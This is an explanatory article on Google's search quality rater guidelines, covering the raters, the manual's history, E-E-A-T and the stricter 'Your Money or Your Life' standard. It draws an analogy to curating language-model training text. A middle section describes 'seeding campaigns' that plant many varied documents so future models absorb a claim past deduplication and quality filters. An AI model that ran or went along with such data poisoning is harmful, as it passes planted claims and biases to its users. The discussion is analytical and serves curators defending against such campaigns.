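# Human quality raters and stricter standards for high-stakes topics, in web search and in AI training text

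## Search raters and the curators of training text

Search quality raters grade search results and web pages against a search engine's written guidelines. Google pays many thousands of them through outside contractors and publishes the manual they use, the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. The manual sets a higher standard of trust for pages about medicines or mortgages than for pages about hobbies, because bad advice could injure or financially ruin the person who follows it. Google calls such high-stakes subjects "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL).

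The people who assemble training text for language models also have to decide which pages to trust. Text about AI is an unusual case for them because it describes the kind of system that will learn from it.

### Why a search engine needs human judges

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are programs that visit publicly accessible pages and follow the links on them to find more. Indexing software then analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores the information in an index, which Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages. When someone types a query, ranking systems find matching pages in the index and put them in order, using factors such as the searcher's location and device. This takes less than half a second, and nobody at Google looks at the results before the searcher sees them.

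Ranking systems rely on signals, measurable clues that tend to go along with quality. Links are the best-known example. A page is more likely to be a trustworthy source if many good pages link to it. Engineers use signals because software has trouble judging reliability directly. Google concedes in its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the rating programme, that its systems "often can't tell from the words or images alone" whether a page is exaggerated or incorrect. Software reads much better now than it did when Google wrote that in November 2023, but nobody can establish from the page itself whether a clinic exists or whether an author has the medical degree that the page advertises.

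Google also has to find out whether its changes improve search. It made more than 4,725 changes in 2022 alone, and each proposed change needs a test. Engineers can't just check the new results against their signals, because the signals are part of what they are adjusting. They can measure how users respond, and Google typically does this by turning a new feature on for 0.1% of people or fewer and comparing their clicks and abandoned queries with those of a control group. But a click shows only that a result attracted someone, and a page promising a false cure may attract many people.

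Google also has human raters evaluate its search results. Its staff draw a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred, and assign them to a group of raters. In one common task, the side-by-side experiment, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one with the proposed change and one without, and explains which is better. Raters also give a Page Quality rating, for how well a page achieves its purpose and how far a reader can trust it, and a Needs Met rating, for how well a result serves the person who typed the query.

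According to the overview, no single rating directly affects where a page ranks. People could never grade all of the web's trillions of pages, so they grade a sample. Google uses the grades in aggregate to measure its automated systems and to supply them with good and bad examples, so that the software can extend the raters' judgment to pages they haven't graded.

### Who the raters are

Google's published counts of its search raters have risen. An earlier Google post gave a count of more than 10,000, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022) gave about 14,000, and the 2023 edition of that overview gave about 16,000. Of those 16,000, roughly 7,000 were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they spoke more than 80 languages.

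Outside vendors employ all of Google's search quality raters. In 2012 the vendors included Lionbridge and Leapforce, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search Quality Raters Instructions Gain New "Page Quality" Guidelines*. Cyrus Shepard, a search marketing consultant, later listed Appen, Lionbridge and Teemwork.ai in *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, and added that the list often changes.

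In January 2024, Google told Appen, an Australian data company, that it would end all its contracts with Appen on 19 March. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) reported that two thousand or more workers in the United States and Canada were affected. Vice reported at the time that many of them worked for RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary that specialises in evaluating search engines. Shepard lost his job in the cut and wrote that, as far as he knew, no raters remained in North America.

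That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Google had counted about 7,000 raters on the continent only months before, far more than the union's estimate of the people affected. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later study of data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, quotes a man who rates search results for Google. Still, because the count of 16,000 predates the break with Appen, it is best read as an indication of scale, although Rijo (2026) was still relying on it in October 2026 in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

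Google selects and instructs raters to stand in for ordinary searchers. They must know the language and the place they rate for. They are supposed to set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics and apply the cultural standards of their locality. They don't need to be experts in the subjects of the pages they grade. Shepard lists minimum requirements such as a high school education, language skills and a computer, for part-time work that pays around $15 an hour in the United States.

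Raters do need to know the manual thoroughly. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in federal court in October 2023 that they have to "understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it". Shepard writes that he failed when he tried to pass without studying, even though he worked full time in search marketing. He then spent about two weeks, on and off, with the study materials and practice tests before he passed, and he says many applicants never do. He also had to sign a strict confidentiality agreement, which is one reason detailed accounts from inside the programme are rare.

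People who pass an entrance test may still be unprepared for some later tasks. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said their employers regularly gave them tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey covered only 160 people, a union helped to run it, and the respondents did many kinds of work for AI companies, so the figure does not measure search raters in particular. Still, it is a reason for some caution about accepting the official description of the training.

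### From leaked manual to public document

Google kept the guidelines confidential for years, but people repeatedly leaked them. Search Engine Roundtable had a copy from April 2007. In October 2011 an anonymous reader sent the site a newer copy, 125 pages long, which it briefly posted (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google's Quality Rating Guidelines Leaked, Again*, 2011).

The version that leaked the following year, dated June 2012, had grown to 161 pages, mostly because of a new section on Page Quality. Raters had until then mainly judged whether a result suited a query, but now they also had to grade the quality of the page itself. The new section was connected to Panda, a recent change to Google's ranking systems aimed at "content farms", websites that published large amounts of thin text to catch search traffic. One example of low-quality writing that Google gave its raters began, "Pandas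 eat bamboo. Pandas eat a lot of bamboo."

Google first published the guidelines itself in 2013, though only in part, as a 43-page document that it described in the preface as a "Cliff's Notes" version. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared this version with the leaked text and listed at least 34 changes. The largest change removed about 50 pages containing the Page Quality instructions and the rating examples.

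The next major revision introduced E-A-T (expertise, authoritativeness and trust) as a way to judge a page and its maker. Rijo notes that accounts differ on whether this happened in 2013 or 2014. The evidence for 2014 is better, because Search Engine Watch's *Google Search Quality Guidelines Now Reward Expertise, Authority, Trust* describes a leaked version 5.0, dated March 2014, and treats E-A-T as new in that version.

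Google published the full 160-page manual for its search quality raters on 19 November 2015. In *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015), Google said it had rewritten the manual to account for smartphone use and would not update the public copy with every change. Jennifer Slegg, a search journalist, compared the public copy with a leaked copy from the previous month and confirmed that this time Google had released the whole document, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015).

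In December 2022 Google added a second E, for experience, in front of the other three criteria, on the idea that first-hand knowledge has its own value. Google (2022) contrasted tax returns, where a reader wants an expert, with software reviews, where someone who has used the product may be just as helpful. The January 2025 edition was the first to define generative AI. As of October 2026, the current edition was dated 11 September 2025 and was 182 pages long.

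Shepard observes that search marketers study the published guidelines for hints about what Google rewards. When a standard is public, outsiders can check and criticise it, but people who want to game the system can also learn what a good page is supposed to look like. Any curator who published a standard for training text would face the same trade-off.

### Training corpora and the people who fill them

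A training corpus is the text from which a language model first learns. Training begins with a network whose internal numbers, or parameters, are random. The network predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The software repeats this process across trillions of words. By the end, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles of argument and many assumptions about how the world usually works, though nobody entered them by hand. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example conversations, which can reinforce or override some of what it learned at first.

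Much of a typical training corpus comes from the same web that search engines crawl. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away large snapshots of the web, and developers also run their own crawlers. Developers add books, scientific papers, computer code and reference works.

A curator is a person or team that decides what enters the corpus and in what proportion. Curators strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, and discard pages in languages they don't need. They commonly score the remaining documents with a small model called a quality classifier and drop those below a chosen threshold. Finally, they set the mixture, for instance by training the model several times on an encyclopedia but only once on a collection of forum posts.

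Curation of training text, like search ranking, is almost entirely automatic because there is far too much text for people to read. As in search, people make a few judgments and software applies them to the rest. People choose the examples of good writing that a classifier learns from and set the threshold for keeping a text.

Mistakes have different consequences in search and in model training. If a bad page ranks too high in search, the reader can see which site it came from, and engineers can push it down the following week. Once a model has trained on a bad page, the page's influence is spread across the parameters and mixed with that of millions of other documents. The developer can't delete it directly, and has to correct the model's behaviour with further training or start again with a cleaner corpus. However, one page among billions usually makes very little difference to a model,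 while a bad page at the top of the search results can mislead everyone who types that query.

A seeding campaign is a coordinated effort to publish text so that future models will learn from it. The organisers write or generate many documents, place them on sites that crawlers visit, and vary the wording so that software for removing duplicates does not catch them. If enough of the documents get through filtering, the training text contains the same claim in many apparently independent places, and the small influence of each document adds up.

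Marketers have long targeted search engines in a similar way, and the January 2025 rater guidelines define "scaled content abuse" as the mass production of pages with little value to readers. But a spammer who wants search traffic eventually needs people to visit the page, while a seeding campaign can succeed even if no one reads its text.

A company could use such a campaign to plant praise of its products, and a government could use one to plant its version of a war. A campaign could also have a benign purpose. People worried about how AI systems will behave could publish thousands of stories in which AI systems are honest and accept correction, hoping that later models will behave the same way. Those stories need not be false or badly written, so a classifier that scores each document for quality would have no basis for dropping them. A curator who wanted to limit such campaigns would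 need another criterion, such as who published the text or how much of the corpus comes from a single source.

### Should text about AI get extra scrutiny?

Google asks its raters to give pages on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) subjects "the most scrutiny" when they grade Page Quality. Should curators of training text do the same for any document that describes AI systems, including research papers, news, fiction, forum posts and marketing?

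The argument for holding training text about AI to a stricter standard is that models learn about AI systems from this text. If it contains many depictions of machines that deceive their makers, or many confident errors about what such systems can do, a model may reproduce some of this in its behavior or its description of itself. One objection is that YMYL ("Your Money or Your Life") standards protect a person who reads one page and acts on it, and a model is not in that position. Another is that a stricter filter could easily remove honest criticism and serious fiction about AI along with low-quality text.

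Google's Page Quality rating would carry over to training text more easily than its Needs Met rating. Needs Met has no direct counterpart in training, because nobody has typed a query. Google instructed raters as early as 2012 to grade Page Quality without regard to any query, and a curator could in principle judge a document the same way, by asking who made it, for what purpose, and whether a reader can rely on it.

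A stricter standard would affect web search and training text differently. A rater gives a poor page about influenza a low grade, but the page stays in Google's index, where a determined searcher can still find it. Curators remove a document that falls below their threshold, so the model never learns from it, though they can instead keep a document and reduce its share of the training mixture. Extra scrutiny for text about AI could therefore mean anything from a second look at doubtful sources to the removal of most writing on the subject.

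## How a rater grades a page

A Page Quality task starts with a web address. The rater opens the page and answers a few preliminary questions, which end the task early if the page doesn't load, is pornographic, is in a foreign language or requires a subscription. Otherwise the rater explores the page and the site it belongs to, notes observations in a grid, sets a slider to a grade and explains the choice in a comment box. The slider has nine positions, made up of five named grades (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest) and the half steps between them.

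Under the September 2025 edition of Google's rater manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), raters first determine the true purpose of a page, then look for harm and deception, and only then judge how well the page achieves its purpose. A page that fails either of the first two steps gets the Lowest rating, however expert or well written it is.

### Purpose, harm and deception

Google accepts almost any purpose, such as selling backpacks or sharing a cat video, as long as the page exists to help people. Raters aren't supposed to rank one purpose above another, so an encyclopedia article shouldn't get a higher rating than a joke just because of its purpose. But the purpose does set the standard for the later steps. A how-to video needs skill, a song needs talent, and medical advice needs to agree with expert consensus.

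A page's real purpose sometimes differs from its advertised one. One of Google's examples is an article about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk, on a site that presents itself as a resource for parents. In the terms of use, the owners admit that a language model may have written parts of some articles, and that the articles are a proof of concept for "AI enthusiasts". The page gets the Lowest rating. Google wants raters to look around the rest of the site because they would miss this kind of information if they read only the article.

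Pages rated Lowest fall into three overlapping groups. Harmful pages encourage violence or self-harm, or mislead people dangerously, such as by giving a false election date or claiming that lemons cure cancer. Untrustworthy pages include scams, impersonations and pages that hide their content behind advertisements. Spammy pages exist to benefit their owners and offer visitors almost nothing.

Raters can rate a page Lowest if they strongly suspect it is a scam, even without proof, and government and university sites get the same check as any other site. Google doesn't allow a Lowest rating just because a page is one-sided, distasteful or offensive to the rater. Google also exempts fiction, satire and folklore from the rule on misleading information, provided the work is clearly entertainment, makes no hard factual claims and harms nobody.

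### Authors, content and reputation

The rater next finds out who runs the site and who created the page. These may be different, as when a newspaper is responsible for its website but a journalist wrote the article. On a forum, a username is enough to identify the writer. A shop or bank has to provide much more, including a way to get help when a payment goes wrong. One of Google's examples is a page about dry socket, a dental condition, on a site that names no author or owner and gives no contact details. Because the page is medical, that omission alone is enough for a Lowest rating.

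The rater then focuses mostly on the main content, which is whatever directly serves the page's purpose, including the page's title. The rest of the page consists of advertisements and supplementary content such as navigation links. Advertisements don't lower the grade unless they get in the way. Google asks raters to spend a few minutes using the main content, by reading the article, playing the game or putting a product in the shopping cart.

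Raters look for effort, originality and talent or skill, and on informational pages they also check accuracy. Effort means that a person worked to make something satisfying. Building a translation tool counts as effort, but running thousands of existing pages through translation software without checking the output does not. Content is original if it isn't available elsewhere or if it first appeared on this page. Google is lenient about talent when ordinary people share a first attempt at a hobby with their friends, but less lenient about factual errors, such as a list of the world's tallest mountains that leaves out Everest.

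Raters must also research the site's reputation in every Page Quality task, because a page can look fine and still be fraudulent. They search for the site's name with a command that excludes the site's own pages, and read what news outlets, experts and customers have written about it. If these independent sources contradict the site's account of itself, raters should believe them over the site. In one of Google's examples, a shop selling children's jungle gyms looked respectable, but customers had reported paying and receiving nothing, and a news article had reported financial fraud.

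A site's reputation depends on the subject. A site famous for funny videos may be a poor source of financial advice. Many small businesses and private individuals have no reputation online, and Google tells raters to treat that as neither good nor bad. The method is slightly circular because raters research reputation on Google, so the evidence they find depends partly on the ranking systems that their grades help to test.

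### Experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust

The rater brings these findings together under E-E-A-T. Google defines the four parts as follows:

- **Experience** is the creator's first-hand or life experience of the topic. Someone who has used a vacuum cleaner has it, and someone who has only read other people's reviews does not.
- **Expertise** is the knowledge or skill that the topic requires. An electrician has it for rewiring a house, and a lover of antique homes may not.
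- **Authoritativeness** is being known as a go-to source. For passport renewal, that is the government's official page.
- **Trust** is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters most because the other three are mainly evidence for it. A swindler's page has low E-E-A-T even if the swindler has years of experience, real skill and a wide reputation for running scams. A manufacturer reviewing its own product knows it better than any customer does but has an obvious reason to praise it, so an ordinary buyer's review can deserve more trust.

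Whether experience or expertise matters more depends on the page's purpose. Google generally wants an expert to write pages that give facts or advice on a high-stakes subject, but it values first-hand experience over credentials when a page shares what something was like. For example, it wants doctors to write a comparison of liver cancer treatments, but it also values a forum where patients describe how they are coping with treatment.

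The line between sharing experience and giving medical advice can be thin. Google lists life expectancy under different liver cancer treatments among the topics best left to experts. Yet it gives its Highest rating to a question-and-answer page about how long most cancer patients live. There, people without medical training describe how long a relative survived after diagnosis. Google reasons that the page offers experience and not medical advice, although a frightened reader may well treat the answers as a forecast.

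Pages that share personal experience also have to be safe and consistent with expert consensus. A new citizen's account of voting for the first time could earn the Highest rating, but it gets the Lowest rating if it gives the wrong polling date, even by accident.

### Choosing the grade

Medium is for pages with "nothing wrong, but nothing special". High requires at least one clear strength: main content that shows a high level of effort, originality or skill, a positive reputation, or a high level of E-E-A-T. Highest requires at least one of these strengths to a very high degree, so a page can receive it without any outside reputation. Google's examples of Highest include an investigative newspaper report, the official source of income tax forms, an amateur cat video that won a festival prize, and a magazine's error page with an unusually good cartoon.

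A single serious weakness is enough for a Low rating. But Google also allows Medium for a page with real strengths and one sign of low quality, and it gives no formula for deciding between the two. One of its examples is a forum thread where dancers share useful experience of washing ballet shoes, on a page cluttered with distractions. Google remarks that "this is not a beauty contest" and rates the page Medium.

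Google tells raters to choose the lower grade when they hesitate between two, and the middle one when they hesitate between three. It also tells them not to struggle with each decision. These rules speed up the work but bias the ratings slightly downward.

### A cookie recipe from start to finish

The manual's examples of pages rated Highest include a chocolate chip cookie recipe on a personal recipe blog. Google explains the grade only briefly, but its rules show how a rater would reach it.

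The rater opens the page and sees that its purpose is to teach visitors to make cookies. The stakes are low, since a mistake will probably waste only some ingredients and an afternoon. The rater then checks that the page really contains a recipe. Another of Google's example pages looks like a list of chicken recipes but consists entirely of links to advertisements, so it gets a Lowest rating at this point, regardless of the remaining steps.

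A blogger runs the cookie page. For a personal site on a harmless subject, an email address or social media link may be all the contact information a rater needs.

Next the rater reads the recipe as someone who wants to bake from it. The blogger has documented extensive experiments with the recipe, which shows effort and gives the page material other sites lack. The rater would also check for missing information. Google gives a Low rating to an apple pie recipe that neither explains how to make a crust nor lists a ready-made one as an ingredient. Google also gives a Low rating to a page with a recipe for Butterbeer, a drink sold at a theme park, because readers have to scroll past photographs and reviews of unrelated park food to reach the instructions.

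A rater who searches for the blogger's reputation might find praise from other cooks. Finding nothing doesn't lower the grade. Either way, the blogger's E-E-A-T is very high, because the experiments on the page are direct evidence of experience and skill, and writing about cookies doesn't require formal qualifications.

The blogger's page has passed the screen, and it earns Highest because it has very strong content and very high E-E-A-T. Google gives only Medium to a casserole recipe that a cookbook author contributed to a newspaper's website. That recipe serves its purpose, but it has no original pictures and no comments from people who have tried it. The blogger's page gets the higher grade, even though the cookbook author has better credentials, because more work evidently went into it.

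### Why a good page can be a bad result

The cookie page keeps its Page Quality grade whatever a searcher types. Its Needs Met rating changes with every query. Google (2023) simplified the definitions of this scale in November 2023, and it now has five main levels:

| Rating | What the result does |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Gives the one specific thing that almost everyone typing the query wants |
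| Highly Meets | Is very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Is helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | Is less helpful, or helps only with an unlikely reading |
| Fails to Meet | Is useless to all or almost all searchers |

The rater has to work out what people probably mean by a query before judging any result. Someone who types "mercury" may want the planet or the chemical element, and good results for either can score well. Almost nobody who types "hot dog" wants a page about overheated dogs, so such a page fails even though it matches both words.

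Most queries can't have a Fully Meets result, so the best grade available is Highly Meets. "Knitting" is one of these queries, because some people want patterns and others want videos, and no site is the official source. "Amazon" is an exception, because nearly everyone who types it wants the shop's website. For "chocolate chip cookie recipe", the blog would probably earn Highly Meets.

The same page would do badly for a question about whether chocolate chip cookies are healthy. Google gives the example of a person who asks whether egg salad is healthy. That person wants to know about calories and fat, so a recipe with no nutritional information doesn't answer the question, however good the recipe is. The two ratings can also diverge over time. A careful guide to the first iPhone suited most people who searched for "iphone" in 2007, but most people who search for it today want the latest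 model, so the guide no longer meets their need even if it is as good as ever.

A poor page is less likely to be a good result, though an excellent page can still be irrelevant to the search. An informational result must be accurate to earn Google's Highly Meets rating, which is for very helpful results. Medical results must also reflect the scientific consensus, unless the searcher is clearly looking for an alternative view.

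Some answers, such as the weather or a sports score, appear in boxes on the results page itself. Raters judge these mainly by what is in the box, since many searchers will never click through to a website. The September 2025 edition added examples involving AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google displays with its results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, Google described the whole revision as minor and said its overall guidance to raters had not changed.

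### Mass-produced and AI-generated pages

The January 2025 edition had brought larger changes. The guidelines grew from 170 to 181 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, largely because Google brought its instructions on Low and Lowest pages into line with its spam policies. PPC Land noted that several new sections, including the one on scaled content abuse, had replaced an old section on "auto-generated" content.

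Under the new rules, a page gets Lowest if all or almost all of its main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with little to no effort, originality or added value. Crediting the original source doesn't help. A page with a little editing or a little original material can get Low instead. Google applies the same test to people who rewrite other sites by hand, and it accepts that an artist may put a lot of work into an image made with generative AI.

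Raters look for signs that a page is AI-generated, but the grade depends on what the page offers. Some coverage made the change sound more like a rule against AI. Goodwin (2025), in a Search Engine Land newsletter, reported that raters "now assess whether content is AI-generated". The manual's tone is wary, though. A reader counted 14 mentions of generative AI in the January edition, most of them warnings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

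Scaled content abuse is easier to recognise from a whole site than from one page, so raters look at several pages before deciding. One example site claims to belong to rabbit breeders but has hundreds of formulaic articles on other subjects, including human tumours. Another claims to help elderly people at home but has an article titled "How Cold Can Chickens Tolerate". Google says it doesn't know how these articles were produced, and it tells raters that they don't need to know either.

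Other examples depend on clumsier mistakes. An article about cancer opens with a language model's disclaimer about its September 2021 knowledge cutoff and stops mid-sentence. An article about the praying mantis digresses into "praying mollusks". Current models rarely make such errors, and anyone who reads the text once before publishing can remove them. To identify fluent AI text, raters have to rely on subtler signs, such as a page that contains only common knowledge or closely follows Wikipedia, but a dull page that a person wrote honestly can show the same signs. Effort, which Google puts first, is also hard to see in finished prose.

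Google has since started explaining these criteria more directly to website owners. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, reported on 2 October that Google had added an explanation of main content, and of how raters judge its quality, to its public advice on making helpful pages. Haynes (2026), in *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'*, predicted from the timing that a significant change to the rankings was coming, but the new advice repeats standards that raters already had.

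### Invented authors and borrowed reputations

One objection to E-E-A-T is that people can fake the signs of it. A spammer can invent a doctor, generate a portrait and write a convincing biography in a few minutes, or publish on a site that readers already trust.

Google treats invented authors as deception. Raters should give the Lowest rating to AI-generated articles credited to made-up people and to any page whose author falsely claims to be a medical professional. If a claim is only exaggerated, the page gets Low. Raters should judge expertise by the content, credentials they can verify and what independent sources have written, rather than accept an author's own claim to be an expert.

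Expired domain abuse is one of the two main ways to borrow another site's reputation. Someone buys a web address that a trusted organisation has given up and fills it with unrelated material. Google's example is an address that once belonged to a group campaigning for rural schools and later carried pages about the Hong Kong lottery. Raters can catch this by looking up older versions of the site in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

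In site reputation abuse, an outside party publishes on an established site mainly to take advantage of that site's standing in search. One example is an apparent review of a food supplement on a news website, which the supplement's maker had written and paid to place there. It is rated Lowest despite a "sponsored content" banner at the top. Google allows ordinary freelance columns, syndicated news and advertising aimed at the publication's own readers. The difference is often the publisher's motive, which a rater can only infer.

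Google also enforces a policy against this practice directly in its search results, but the policy has run into regulatory trouble. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (August 2026), Google announced that it would adjust enforcement in the European Economic Area after discussions with the European Commission. It also warned that too broad a reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act could stop it from dealing with real manipulation.

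These checks work best when a fake contradicts the public record. A rater can discover that a famous hospital never employed a surgeon, or that a school's old web address now advertises loans. An invented hobbyist with a small blog is much harder to catch, because real hobbyists often have no public record either, and Google tells raters not to penalize them for that. Fakers can also plant supporting evidence. Google warns that a business may write its own customer reviews, but raters have limited time to investigate during each task.

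## The stricter standard for pages that could cause serious harm

Raters can't investigate every page thoroughly in the time they have, so Google asks them to be most careful with topics where a mistake could hurt someone. Google calls a topic "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) if content about it could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society.

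### How a rater recognises a high-stakes topic

The definition covers harm to the page's reader, to other people the reader affects, and to groups or a whole society affected by what readers do. For example, if a parent follows bad advice about a fever, the child suffers.

Some topics qualify because they are dangerous in themselves, such as self-harm or violent extremism. Others qualify because a page that gets them wrong could do damage, such as the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, or what to do in an earthquake. Google sorts the possible harms into four categories:

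- **Health or Safety** covers mental, physical and emotional health, and any form of safety, including safety online.
- **Financial Security** covers people's ability to support themselves and their families.
- **Government, Civics & Society** covers elections and voting, issues of public interest, trust in public institutions, and topics that could harm groups of people.
- **Other** covers anything else that could hurt people or the welfare of society.

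A topic is high-stakes only if the harm could come from the topic itself. A page that sells pencils could contain a computer virus, but that doesn't make pencils a high-stakes topic.

Raters who are unsure whether a topic is YMYL ask whether a careful person would turn to experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could cause harm. If so, the topic is probably YMYL. It probably isn't if most people would be content to ask their friends about it casually.

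Google describes YMYL as a spectrum and says that many or most topics are not on the high-stakes end. These are some of its examples:

| Type of page | Clearly YMYL | Possibly YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
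| News | Ongoing violence | A car accident | A local school basketball game |
| Shopping and reviews | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

The car review is a surprising entry in the middle column, since a car is expensive and an unsafe one can kill people. Google puts it there because many people ask friends and family about cars. But people also ask friends about medicines and investments, so raters still have to judge for themselves when casual advice is good enough.

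### From a list of page types to a test of harm

Google introduced the YMYL category in 2014, according to its paper *How Google Fights Disinformation* (Google, 2019). The paper defined it largely by listing types of page: financial transactions and information, medical and legal information, news articles, and official information that citizens need. In 2016 Google also told raters to give lower grades to informational pages with demonstrably inaccurate content or debunked conspiracy theories.

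A list of page types is easy to apply, but it groups together pages with very different stakes. A report on a school basketball game and a report on a riot are both news, and a pencil shop and an online pharmacy both take payments.

In July 2022, Google rewrote its definition of YMYL to focus on topics that "require a high level of accuracy to prevent significant ...", according to the change log in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). Google also added a table of examples. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022) described the new definitions as mostly about how far content can harm individuals or society. A pencil shop still has to show customers how to get help with a payment because it handles money, even though pencils aren't a high-stakes topic.

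In the September 2025 edition, Google renamed the "YMYL Society" category "Government, Civics & Society" and expanded it. The old category covered topics that could harm groups of people, issues of public interest or trust in public institutions, according to the earlier wording quoted in Briefly's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Updated 9/11*, an aggregator's page. Google added election and voting information and any other informational topic about government, civics or society that affects people's lives.

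This was probably closer to a clarification than the expansion described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content*. Google's 2019 paper had already included information that citizens need, and a table in the new edition still lists "How to vote" under the old name, "YMYL Society", apparently left over from an earlier version. The final phrase is very broad. Nearly everything a town council does affects somebody's life, so raters have to judge how much harm an error could do.

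### The same weak page about socks and about medicine

Suppose a blogger called Sam writes a short, clear post about how much yarn a pair of socks needs. Sam gives a first name and an email address, cites no sources, and gets the figures right. Sam then writes a post about how much of a painkiller to give a small child. It is just as short and clear, and again the figures are correct and no sources are cited.

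The sock post would probably get a Medium rating. It serves its purpose, and as with the cookie recipe, an email address is enough contact information and a lack of outside reputation doesn't matter. With more work, Sam could earn a High rating. Google gives that rating to a forum post about a knitting technique by someone who has knitted socks for over 20 years and shares pictures of her own version. On a topic like this, popularity and readers' reviews can also be evidence of a good reputation.

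The painkiller post would get a Low rating at best. On a YMYL topic, Google looks at what experts in the field think of a site and treats recommendations from professional societies as strong evidence, so praise from readers isn't enough. A first name and an email address are also too little information about who is responsible for medical advice. If Sam left out even those, the page would get Lowest.

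The main problem is that nothing suggests Sam has any medical training. Google gives Low ratings to a page about how long the flu lasts and a page about picking stocks because there is no evidence that their authors are experts. It doesn't cite any factual errors in the flu page. A good reputation can't make up for missing expertise when the page's purpose requires it.

If Sam's figures were 50% too high in both posts, a knitter would buy wool she doesn't need, and the sock post might fall to Low, because Google treats mild inaccuracies as a sign of low quality. A parent who trusted the medical post could poison a child, so that page would get Lowest. The medical topic therefore lowers the rating by about one grade, whether Sam's figures are right or wrong.

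A worried parent usually can't check a dose, and neither can most raters, so raters have to rely on the author's qualifications instead. This may seem unfair, because a correct page by a careful amateur who has read the medical literature can get a lower grade than a page by a careless professional whose mistakes the rater doesn't notice.

One of Google's own examples shows how easily non-specialists make mistakes. It gives the Lowest rating to an article that offers a cure for stomach flu and contradicts standard medical guidance. Google says the topic is YMYL because many people go to hospital or die because of the flu each year, but that is true of influenza, which is a different illness from stomach flu.

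### Expert consensus and personal experience

On YMYL topics, Google expects a page to be accurate and consistent with well-established expert consensus, meaning what authorities in the field widely agree on. Raters who are unsure of the consensus look it up, as far as the time for the task allows. If a claim seems wildly improbable and no independent, trustworthy source supports it, raters treat it as unsubstantiated.

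Some questions have no single established answer, and a page isn't misleading just because it takes a side on one. Google's example is the relative effectiveness of different healthcare systems. Raters should call a one-sided article harmfully misleading only if it could cause harm and is also clearly inaccurate, contrary to expert consensus or without reasonable evidence.

Alternative medicine is harder to rate. Google tells raters that leading practitioners of acupuncture and herbal therapy can be experts in their fields, and that their websites differ from those of people with no knowledge or experience. But a page that claims crystals can help cure cancer gets the Lowest rating. An acupuncturist's informed description of a treatment could therefore get a high rating, as long as it doesn't make dangerous claims about what the treatment cures.

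A more basic objection is that the consensus is sometimes wrong. If a doctor correctly warned that a common drug was dangerous before most specialists agreed, a rater would have trouble telling the warning from a crank's, and Google's rule would probably lead the rater to give the page the wrong grade. The rule is still reasonable for raters who aren't specialists, because most pages that contradict settled medical advice are mistaken.

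Google also counts damage to trust in public institutions as a harm. The rule is aimed at claims without reasonable evidence rather than at criticism in general, and Google gives its Highest rating to a newspaper investigation of environmental toxicity, a YMYL subject. But the YMYL category is broad. It includes the Flat Earth Society's homepage, on the grounds that the page undermines trust in scientific institutions such as the US agency that issues alerts about dangerous weather, although the page is unlikely to lead many readers to ignore those alerts.

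As with liver cancer, Google allows for personal experience on other high-stakes topics. Someone who has been pregnant can explain how she arranged pillows to sleep comfortably and safely, but Google wants experts to say which sleeping pills are safe during pregnancy.

Pages that give dangerous advice still get poor ratings. On a question-and-answer page about smoking and chest pain, one person replied that it was fine to keep smoking and take aspirin for the pain. Another warned against cigarettes but suggested marijuana instead. The page gets the Lowest rating because someone with chest pain might find it through a search and put off seeing a doctor.

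### How Google ranks results for high-stakes searches

Raters' grades don't directly move a page up or down, but Google has said that its ranking software also treats YMYL topics differently. Its main statement on this is in the disinformation paper, which it presented at the Munich Security Conference in February 2019, according to *Fighting disinformation across our products* (Canegallo, 2019). Google wrote that when its algorithms detect that a query relates to a YMYL topic, its ranking systems give more weight to factors such as the authoritativeness, expertise and trustworthiness of the pages.

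A search for a child's painkiller dose should therefore favour established sources more strongly than a search for a sock pattern. The paper doesn't specify how much extra weight these factors get.

The software makes this decision about the query, whereas a rater makes it about the page. The software must also handle searches that nobody has made before, which at the time were 15% of each day's queries. Many are presumably new wordings of familiar questions, but if the software fails to recognize that an unusual one is medical, it may not apply the extra weight.

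Google described a similar adjustment for emergencies. After an attack or a disaster, people search for news before reporters have established the facts, and others publish false stories to attract them. While a crisis is developing, Google's systems give more weight to authoritative sources than to pages that are newer or match the query's wording more exactly. This makes rumours less visible, but it could also delay an accurate report from an unknown witness.

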